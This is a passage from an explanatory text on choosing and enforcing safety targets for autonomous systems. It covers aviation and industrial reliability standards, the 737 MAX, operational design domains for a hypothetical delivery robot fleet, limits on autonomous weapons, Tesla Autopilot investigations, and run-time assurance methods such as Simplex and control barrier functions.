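| 1 to 3 in a million | 1 | c |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | e |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 4 | none |

An hourly rate suits a function that works often or all the time, like the delivery robot's vehicle detector. IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure on demand for a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, expresses these limits as at most one dangerous failure per 10 demands for SIL 1, per 100 for SIL 2, per 1,000 for SIL 3 and per 10,000 for SIL 4.

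These numbers apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, as the software company itemis explains. Faults in the specification or the software have no meaningful failure probability of this kind, so the standard adds requirements for the development process at each level. A delivery robot's detector could have hardware that meets SIL 2 and still miss a half-hidden child every time because of the filter an engineer chose.

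The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, generally required PL d for safety-related control functions, along with an architecture in which no single fault disables the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each function. For example, an emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1. A protective stop, which halts the robot when a safety device such as a light barrier detects someone, needs PL d or SIL 2. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

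The new edition also creates a class of weak robots that usually need only PL b, which allows their safety functions to be less reliable because the robots can do little harm. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the limits for this class as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. The delivery robots would not qualify, since they move at more than five times that speed and the standard covers only industrial robots.

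### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation ties the permitted failure rate directly to the severity of the outcome. The FAA sets out these limits for large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
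| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of these accidents, and concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one occurrence per billion flight hours.

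If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have it about once in 333 years. If all 100 failures occurred at that rate, one of them would happen about every three years. The one-in-a-billion figure is less precise than it looks, because both the 10 per cent and the 100 were rough assumptions.

The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under these rules have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not rely on it alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA adds that these values are not goals for the accident rate.

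### Targets set by comparison

The Concorde figure started from the accident record of existing aircraft, and the ACAS X team judged its system against TCAS. Driverless vehicles are often compared with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, refers to "careful and competent human drivers". A target based on human driving is easy to understand, and it becomes stricter if people drive more safely.

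Someone still has to decide which people to compare the robot with. Suppose human couriers in the delivery company's town have 4 collisions per million crossings, and the 10% who rush account for half of those collisions. The other 90%, who are careful, then have about 2.2 per million. A fleet with 3 per million would be safer than the average courier but less safe than a careful one. The fleet's target of 1 per million is lower than both human rates.

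The comparison also has to cover the same streets, hours and kinds of harm. A car that hits a courier nearly always hurts a person, but in the example only one robot collision in 50 does, so the robots look worse if we count collisions than if we count injuries. But the courier chose the job, while the people hurt in robot collisions are drivers and passers-by. And if cheap robot delivery leads people to order more parcels, some of the robots' collisions will happen on deliveries that couriers would not have made, even if each crossing is safer than a courier's.

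### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false high readings soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

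Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the United States accident investigation agency, Boeing rated this failure as "major" in normal flight. For this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, could counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately relieve the force on the control column, and would follow memorised procedures.

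The rating affected how many sensors the design needed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing did not rate the failure as hazardous enough to require redundant features such as multiple sensors. The aircraft's flying hours before the first crash suggest roughly one sensor failure per million hours, which is well within the limit for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor at any failure rate. The "major" rating allowed Boeing to use one sensor but did not require it to. The committee notes that the version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker uses two.

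Boeing checked its assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that the crews later faced. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

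Some of Boeing's own results gave it reason to doubt that pilots would always react in time. In 2012, during simulated tightening turns, one test pilot reacted to the failure in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the outcome catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Transportation Committee found no sign that it had told the FAA. The test did not directly contradict the "major" rating, because that rating applied to normal flight conditions and these turns lay outside them.

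In December 2015 someone asked in another email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Participants at a meeting in June 2016 discussed false sensor readings and concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. But an international panel of aviation authorities, which the committee quotes, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with how pilots responded on three flights, the two that crashed and an earlier one that landed safely with the same fault. The responses differed from the assumptions on all three.

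The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports. The FAA's own review (2021) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew errors. It asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and to consider what happens if they do not.

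The delivery company's calculation for stalled robots also depends on how quickly human operators react. If several alarms sound at once, for example, operators may react slowly, and vehicles may hit one stalled robot in 10 instead of one in 100. Stalls alone would then cause 2 collisions per million crossings, twice the target for all causes together.

### Who may choose the number

Engineers have a claim to choose the target because they know what each level of safety would require. They also make many such choices by default. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI systems. All six considered ethics useful, but none said that their development practices took it into account. They argue that even where a company has policies, small decisions are left to individual developers. Six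 interviews are too few to show how common this is, but how heavily a planning program penalizes collisions could easily be one of these decisions.

Suppose the fleet's robots must wait an extra half minute per crossing to reduce the risk of a collision from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. They would wait about 15,000 more hours a year to prevent about 16 collisions, or roughly 900 hours for each collision prevented. Engineers can calculate this trade-off, but not whether it is worth accepting, and drivers, residents and the company may reasonably disagree about that.

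The company can argue that it pays for the waiting and is liable for the damage, so it has good reason to weigh both. But it also gains from fast deliveries, while other people bear most of the risk of injury. According to Claims Journal, lawmakers suggested that Boeing wanted to cut costs and bring the 737 MAX to market quickly.

These conflicts of interest are a reason to let the public decide through a regulator, as happened with the Concorde figure. A regulator can apply the same limit to every company and consider people who never use the service. But developers may then stop thinking about safety beyond the rules. A developer of medical software told Vakkuri and colleagues that the team thought about ethics less because the regulations were so strict. The researchers still concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues and forces them to take those issues into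 account.

The people exposed to the risk have the strongest moral claim to a say, since they may be hurt without having agreed to it. In the delivery company's town, these are mainly drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Consulting them is more realistic than giving each of them a veto, which would let one objector stop every robot and, by the same logic, every car. They may know that schoolchildren run across a particular street at half past three, and they can say whether they would accept slower deliveries in exchange for fewer collisions.

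Miracchi proposes that roboticists work with ethicists, lawyers and policy experts to determine which kinds of uncertainty are permissible. The roboticists would provide concrete grounds for claims about control, and the others would raise and refine the questions. Miracchi expects values to differ between societies and argues for mutually acceptable standards that don't require everyone to adopt Western views about permissible uncertainty. This divides the expert work sensibly but gives no explicit role to the people at risk. A defensible arrangement for the delivery fleet would have engineers publish what several targets would cost, residents comment, and the regulator choose.

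### Errors that matter more than their rate

A fleet can meet its target and still treat some people unfairly. Suppose cyclists make up 5 per cent of the traffic on the streets the robots cross but are involved in half of the collisions. The risk to each cyclist is then 19 times the risk to any other road user, even if the total stays below 2 collisions a year. Miracchi raises this concern about weapons, asking whether a system is biased towards certain errors, and compares the problem to racism in face recognition software.

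The company could set a separate target for each group. This would deal with much of the unfairness if someone thinks of the right groups and the developers can collect enough data on small ones.

A deeper objection concerns weapons that select and attack people. Miracchi quotes Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who argue that such a weapon reduces its victim to "a data point" in machinery with no conception of what it means to take a life. On this view, a lower error rate does not remove the wrong, because even a killing without technical error treats a person as an object.

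Miracchi replies that these weapons are tools, not agents, so the question is whether their users know enough and are suitably constrained. Miracchi cites Horowitz and Scharre, who point out that a pilot who fires at a target beyond visual range already relies entirely on sensors and computers. But Miracchi concedes that people who specify only a type of target do not know which individuals the weapon will attack, and leaves open whether that is acceptable. The reply weakens the claim that the machine itself commits the wrong, but it does not show that a low error rate is enough.

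The objection is much weaker for delivery robots, since nobody intends them to hit anyone. But a rate cannot justify every accident involving them either. If a robot injures a cyclist because of a fault that the developers knew about and could cheaply have fixed, the company cannot excuse itself by saying it had only one other collision that year.

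## Setting the conditions of use

The delivery company can lower its collision rate by improving the robots or by keeping them out of situations they handle badly. The developers may need a year to build a better detector, but the manager can remove a street from the robots' map this afternoon. Every restriction reduces the number of deliveries, however, so the company has to work out which restrictions its reliability target requires and write them down precisely enough for people and software to follow.

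### Writing an operational design domain

For vehicles, the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a vocabulary from the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes J3016's definition of the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The restrictions may concern the environment, the place, the time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

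One car can have several ODDs. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) describes one feature that drives by itself in dense motorway traffic and another that finds a space in a designated car park. The level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, determines what happens at the edge of an ODD. At Level 2 a driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives unsupervised but may prompt a person to take over when it leaves its ODD. At Level 4 it must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, and at Level 5 the ODD is unlimited. The delivery robots carry no driver, so they would have to be able to stop safely by themselves, as Level 4 requires.

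ODDs vary widely. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* describes slow shuttles that follow set routes through a town among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system limited to dry, four-lane divided roads. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for writing such descriptions, sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle itself. The delivery company could use the same groups, although its robots are not road vehicles. The limits in this table are invented, except for the rain limit, which is the standard's example of light rain.

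| Group | Condition | Limit for the delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Pavements on the company's map of one town |
| Scenery | Streets to cross | At most 7 metres wide, speed limit of 30 mph or less, a vehicle coming at most 1 per cent of the time |
| Scenery | Exclusions | Roadworks, and the street outside the school from 3.15 to 4 pm |
| Environment | Rain and snow | Less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, no snow |
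| Environment | Light | Daylight, with a limit on crossings in low sun |
| Environment | Connection | A working radio link to the control room |
| Dynamic elements | Robot's speed | 1.4 metres a second in the dry, 1 metre a second in rain |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | No crossing within 50 metres of an emergency crew at work |

Under ISO's rules, a general condition includes every more specific condition it covers. A designer who approves "rain" without giving a maximum intensity has therefore approved even a cloudburst, and one who approves a zone has approved everything inside it apart from stated exclusions. If the zone contains a weekly market and nobody thinks to exclude it, the robots are allowed to drive through the market.

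Conditions can also depend on each other. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. Under the delivery fleet's similar rule, a robot slows to 1 metre a second in rain and needs 7 seconds instead of 5 to cross a 7-metre street, so a gap in traffic that is long enough on a dry day may be too short on a wet one. If the designers lower the speed, they also have to lengthen the gap that the planning program requires.

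ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes the robot, from the "target operational domain", which describes the place where people want to use it. The developer writes the ODD and, before deployment, should compare it with what the other parties need. A city council could also write its own ODD as part of a tender. The ODD and the target operational domain will rarely match, and ISO accepts that no written ODD can cover everything in a real town. The robots therefore need a safe response, such as waiting at the kerb, to conditions outside their ODD, and a run-time monitor or an operator to detect those conditions.

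### How much low sun the target allows

Cho's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems* (2020) proposes finding the boundary by identifying the conditions that affect risk and including only the combinations for which the risk is acceptable. Cho demonstrated the method on a simple forward collision avoidance system. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* adds that if developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough under the stated conditions, they may need to restrict those conditions further.

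On busy streets, a robot that looks twice has at least 1.23 collisions per million crossings, which exceeds the delivery company's target of 1. The company could average these streets with safer ones, but it decides to exclude them from the conditions of use and keep any margin below the target for crossings in low sun.

On quiet streets, the probability that a vehicle is coming is 0.01. The detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles and correctly reports 95 per cent of empty streets as clear. In low sun, the second look repeats the first, so its probabilities do not affect the calculation.

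| Step | Ordinary light | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is coming and both looks miss it | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| The street is empty and both looks report "clear" | 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8935 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 |
| Chance of a vehicle after two "clear" reports (first row divided by the sum of both) | 1.12 in a million | 106.3 in a million |
| Chance of a collision (one tenth of that) | 0.112 in a million | 10.63 in a million |

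If x is the share of crossings that happen in low sun, the fleet meets its target when

0.112 × (1 − x) + 10.63 × x ≤ 1

which gives

x ≤ (1 − 0.112) / (10.63 − 0.112) = 0.084

At most about 8.4 per cent of crossings, or 420 of the daily 5,000, may therefore happen in low sun. If the true share is 10 per cent, the rate is 1.16 per million, and the manager has to move about 80 crossings a day to another time or street.

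This limit holds only if nothing else ever causes a collision. The developers had allotted only 0.6 of the 1 in a million to missed vehicles, which lowers the limit to 4.6 per cent, or about 230 crossings a day. The limit also holds only if the detector misses no more vehicles in glare than at other times. If it misses 5 per cent of vehicles in low sun, the limit falls from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent, even if the whole target is allotted to missed vehicles.

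Each crossing in low sun still carries more than ten times the target risk. If the company applied Cho's rule to each combination of conditions separately, it would exclude all these crossings. An average makes sense for limiting yearly collisions, but it is less fair to people on east-west streets, where most of the risky crossings would happen because the sun shines along the road in the morning and evening.

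The manager has to turn the percentage limit into a rule about place and time that a robot can follow at the kerb. The rule might forbid crossings when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 30 degrees of the direction in which the robot looks for traffic. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, and anyone can check the result. The rule would also stop robots from crossing on cloudy evenings without glare, but a rule that depended on cloud cover would be harder to check.

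### Fences, targets and time limits

Makers of industrial machines have a similar concept, "intended use", meaning the tasks and surroundings that the instructions describe. Safety engineers also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing over a fence to free a jammed part. For mobile robots, Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* suggests conditions such as having no people, hazardous substances or other machines in the work area. It notes that highly automated systems, such as driverless metros and robots in safety cages, already work in closed settings. In very open surroundings, engineers generally have to accept less automation or very slow robots. The delivery company has good reason to run its robots at walking pace because it cannot fence off the town.

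Limits on autonomous weapons cover what they may attack and where they may operate. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, armed forces typically use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where no civilians are present, or set up barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

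The ICRC wants binding limits on the type of target, on the duration, scale and area of operation, and on the situations of use, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of a strike, so the ICRC argues that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

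The same reasoning applies to the delivery fleet, with less at stake. A manager who approves 40 named streets for daylight use can walk along each one and consider what might happen there, but approving "the town centre" would cover many situations the manager hasn't thought about.

### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups such measures into three kinds of control. The last column applies this scheme to the delivery fleet.

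| Control over | Autonomous weapon | Delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The system's parameters of use | Limits on targets, area, time and the weapon's effects, plus a mechanism that deactivates it outside them | Approved streets and hours, a maximum speed, an automatic stop |
| The environment | Exclusion zones, physical barriers, warnings to civilians | Trimmed hedges and painted crossing points, if the council agrees |
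| Interaction between people and the system | A trained supervisor who can veto an attack or deactivate the weapon | An operator who can halt a robot |

Boulanin and colleagues argue for combining limits on targets, control of the environment and human supervision, because each has gaps. A weapon recognises its targets by features such as heat, weight or shape, which may not reveal that a soldier has surrendered and is now legally protected. Civilians and soldiers may also drive the same type of vehicle. Barriers can keep civilians away from a stretch of sea or desert, but hardly from a city. An enemy can also jam the radio link that the supervisor needs. If jamming is likely, users need stricter limits on targets and a reliable automatic shutdown.

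The report draws on a workshop in June 2019, where experts discussed fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They found no combination of measures that suited every case. For a weapon that attacks objects, limits on its use and surroundings might sometimes make supervision unnecessary. For one that attacks people, Boulanin and colleagues think those limits would probably never be enough on their own, because a person's legal status can change from one moment to the next. These are expert judgements that nobody tested in the field.

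Supervision can also be expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which running a group of robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one additional safety officer. Even if parcels don't count as payloads, the delivery company would need 101 people for its 100 robots, so it would gain little over employing couriers. The company also has little power over the environment, since it cannot clear pedestrians off the pavement. Most of its control has to come from limits on the robots, although Boulanin and colleagues insist that, for weapons, earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use.

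### Does confinement make a robot predictable?

iPRAW calls limits in time and space "boxed autonomy" and warns against expecting too much of them. In its view, predictability is a technical feature of the system. Limits may help a commander to reduce the harm that the system does inside the box, but they do not make the system itself more predictable.

The delivery fleet partly supports this. Moving a robot from busy streets to quiet ones cuts the collision risk after two looks from 1.23 to 0.11 in a million, but the detector still misses 1 per cent of vehicles, and the developers are no better able to predict which ones. If the robot's software occasionally stops it mid-road for no reason anyone can find, it will do the same on quiet streets, though fewer cars can hit it there. The ICRC's proposal is consistent with iPRAW's point because it would ban unpredictable weapons outright instead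 of restricting their use.

Excluding low sun, by contrast, lets people predict how often the robots will collide. Suppose the developers assume that the errors in the two looks are always independent and forecast 0.11 collisions per million on quiet streets. If one crossing in ten takes place in low sun, the true rate is about ten times higher. Once the manager rules out low sun, the forecast is correct, even though the detector has not changed.

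Boulanin and colleagues use "unpredictability" in this wider sense when they say that it generally grows with the area and duration of a weapon's operation. iPRAW is right about the system taken by itself, but a manager has to predict what the system will do in particular surroundings. Limits can help with that, but only if someone knows which conditions cause trouble and the robot stays inside the limits. A robot whose position estimate is off by 20 metres may cross an excluded street while its software shows it on an approved one.

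### What the robot can do and what it ought to do

A robot may be able to do something safely that it ought not to do. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore propose a "moral operational design domain", which covers both what a system can do and what it ought to do. Their example is a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used for driving nails. Everyone understands this, and responsibility for misuse clearly lies with the user. Proper use is often much less obvious for a complex automated system, so they want designers to define it explicitly.

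A delivery robot can travel along a pavement 1.2 metres wide without touching anyone but still force a wheelchair user coming the other way to turn back or go into the road. It can also disturb a group of mourners outside a church by passing between them. Neither problem would show up in the collision rate. When moral reasons favour a delivery that the robot cannot make safely, such as taking medicine to a housebound man in the snow, the company should send a person.

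To define a moral domain, designers would first describe the physical surroundings and how people and the system interact there. They would then look for the relevant moral reasons, using earlier cases, interviews and workshops. For an automated car, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list safety, shorter journeys and greater independence for older people, and note that these can conflict.

Some of these limits can be built into the system. Geofencing keeps a vehicle within a mapped area, and flight envelope protection stops pilots from taking an aircraft beyond its operating limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. They expect the boundaries to stay blurred, and want people to decide when a system should depart from its moral domain and whether to use it at all in a given setting.

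Blurred boundaries don't easily meet ISO's requirement for objective ones. The company can turn some moral reasons into measurements. For example, a minimum pavement width of 2 metres would leave room for wheelchair users, and software can check the width against a map. Consideration for mourners is harder to measure, so somebody at the company has to find out about the funeral and close the street to robots for the afternoon. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the idea in discussions across several disciplines and illustrated it with two scenarios, so it still needs a trial on a working system.

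### Vague conditions and gradual widening

Some conditions are too vague to check, such as "fair weather conditions" and "optimal road maintenance" in another of Standardland's examples, a motorway system. Two operators could easily disagree about whether drizzle counts as fair weather, and the company and the injured person almost certainly would after an accident. A figure such as 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour settles the question only if someone measures the rain where the robot is, because a gauge elsewhere in town may record light rain during a cloudburst in the next district.

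Precise conditions can still become too wide. Suppose a restaurant chain offers the delivery company a contract for early-evening meals, and the share of quiet-street crossings in low sun rises from 8 to 15 per cent. Collisions from missed vehicles then rise from 0.95 to 1.69 per million crossings, even though the robots are unchanged and the sales team may notice only a few extra orders. ISO accepts that developers may widen an ODD step by step, but the company should redo the calculation before it signs the contract. There is similar pressure in war. The ICRC reports a recent trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and against which targets.

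### Tesla's Autopilot

Designers may also leave it to the user to keep a system within its conditions. Cho examined accidents and research on human cognition and identified three ways drivers fail at this. They may be unable to observe that the car has left its ODD, fail to notice observable signs that it has, or not know which conditions make up the ODD. Possible causes include too much trust in the automation and a poor understanding of its limits. At the delivery company, a shop assistant who sends out robots from a windowless stockroom could not tell that the sun was low.

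Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers the car and keeps its distance from traffic while the driver supervises. According to Associated Press (2024), safety advocates have long objected that Tesla designed it only for limited-access highways. Drivers could still use it on other roads.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its first investigation of Autopilot without identifying a defect trend. It noted that drivers who ignored the car's alerts could lose the use of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. In a later investigation, which began in August 2021, NHTSA analysed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, for example because data were missing, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash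 or make it less severe.

These figures suggest that the supervision the design relied on was missing in many crashes. They do not show how many crashes happened outside the roads Autopilot was intended for, or how its crash rate compares with that of other cars. NHTSA concluded that Level 2 systems need adequate ways of keeping drivers engaged, and controls on use that suit the system's design and what drivers expect of it.

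In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to update their software. Its defect report, which NHTSA quotes, acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the update covered use of the steering feature outside controlled-access highways and could eventually suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were in charge. Drivers could therefore still use the feature on other roads.

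NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In preliminary tests with the car's camera covered, it found that the update made no difference to when driver warnings began. A limit that drivers can switch off gives little protection against drivers who want to ignore it, and Associated Press also reports that owners could decline or reverse parts of the remedy.

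By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99 per cent) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how many cars have the software, not whether drivers now keep to the intended roads. Not every crash involving Autopilot should count against its conditions of use. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

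NHTSA has since examined Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires supervision. In October 2024 it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that included driving through red lights. Poor visibility concerns the conditions of use, but any system meant for town streets has to handle red lights.

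On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and it plans to expand to more locations. NHTSA's notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over when conditions change, and Tesla itself has to keep the cars within their conditions of use.

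## Enforcing limits while the robot runs

When nobody on board can take over, a written limit only works if part of the machine enforces it. The delivery company has decided that its robots must not cross in low sun or have more than one collision per million crossings. A run-time monitor, a separate part of the system that checks the robot while it works, enforces these limits by blocking or replacing unsafe actions.

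*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic idea of run time assurance as splitting control between two parts. One pursues the task, and the other changes the first part's commands only when safety requires it. The safety part can be much simpler than the first, which makes it easier to verify.

### Simplex: a simple controller that takes over

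The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It combines a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup controller and a switch between them. In the delivery robot, the complex controller might be a neural network that steers along the pavement, while the backup only brakes. Suppose the robot must not roll off the kerb before it has permission to cross. Ten times a second, the system goes through three steps:

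1. It takes the network's next command and predicts the robot's position and speed a tenth of a second later.
2. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the robot before the kerb from there.
3. If so, it passes the command to the wheels. If not, the backup brakes.

The second step is necessary because a robot can still be within a limit when it can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The delivery robot travels at 1.4 metres a second. If it can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.98 metres to stop, so the backup must take over while the robot is still at least that far from the kerb.

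Designers choose the limit, the backup's manoeuvre, any extra margin and when the network regains control. If the network regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may steer towards the kerb again, and the robot will jerk as control switches back and forth between the network and the backup. Designers can avoid this by keeping the backup in charge until an operator releases the robot.

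In return, the robot stays on the pavement whatever the network commands, provided that it starts from a position where the backup can stop it. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the backup and the switching software must also run correctly. The guarantee also fails if the real machine differs significantly from the designers' model. For example, if wet leaves halve the robot's braking, it needs 1.96 metres to stop and ends up almost a metre into the road.

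Because the guarantee does not depend on the network, developers can update the network without proving safety again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup. The backup can be hard to verify if it is also a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands.

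The complex controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex backup intervenes abruptly, which can wear out motors and shake whatever the robot is carrying. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a number, h, that designers define so that it is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the very edge of safety. For a robot approaching the kerb, they can use

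h = 2bd − v²

where d is the distance to the kerb, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking available. When h is zero, only full braking will stop the robot in time. The software accepts a command only if

dh/dt + k × h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. This inequality lets h fall quickly while it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For this robot, dh/dt is −2v(b + u), where u is the acceleration, and the inequality becomes

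u ≤ kh / (2v) − b

With b and k both set to 1, a robot still moving at 1.4 metres a second has these limits:

| Distance to kerb (metres) | h | Highest permitted acceleration (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 4.04 | 0.44 |
| 2.38 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 1.04 | −0.63 |
| 0.98 | 0 | −1 |

At each moment the software picks the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. It therefore starts slowing the robot 2.38 metres from the kerb. If the designers set k to 5, the robot can keep its speed until it is 1.26 metres away, but then has to brake harder.

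Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h is at least zero, so there is always a permitted command. But the guarantee again depends on the model. With k at 5, the robot begins to brake 1.26 metres from the kerb, and on wet leaves it needs 1.96 metres to stop. The designers can allow for the leaves by setting b to 0.5, but then the robot starts slowing 2.24 metres from the kerb on dry days too.

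A rule about keeping away from cyclists requires an h that accounts for their movements, which is harder to find than one for a fixed kerb. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large safe region the key challenge when designers define h in advance like this.

### Shields that cap the computed risk

A robot forbidden from taking any action that risked a collision would never leave the kerb. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced a shield that permits actions if they meet safety requirements with high probability, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated decisions for service robots.

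A shield of this kind uses a Markov decision process to predict the results of each action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose a risk threshold and a number of steps to look ahead. For each action, the shield computes the probability of an accident within those steps, assuming the robot behaves as safely as possible afterward. It permits the action if this probability is at or below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits only those whose risk is within a chosen margin of the safest action's. A robot in the middle of the road with a car approaching may need this exception, because every option could carry a risk above the threshold.

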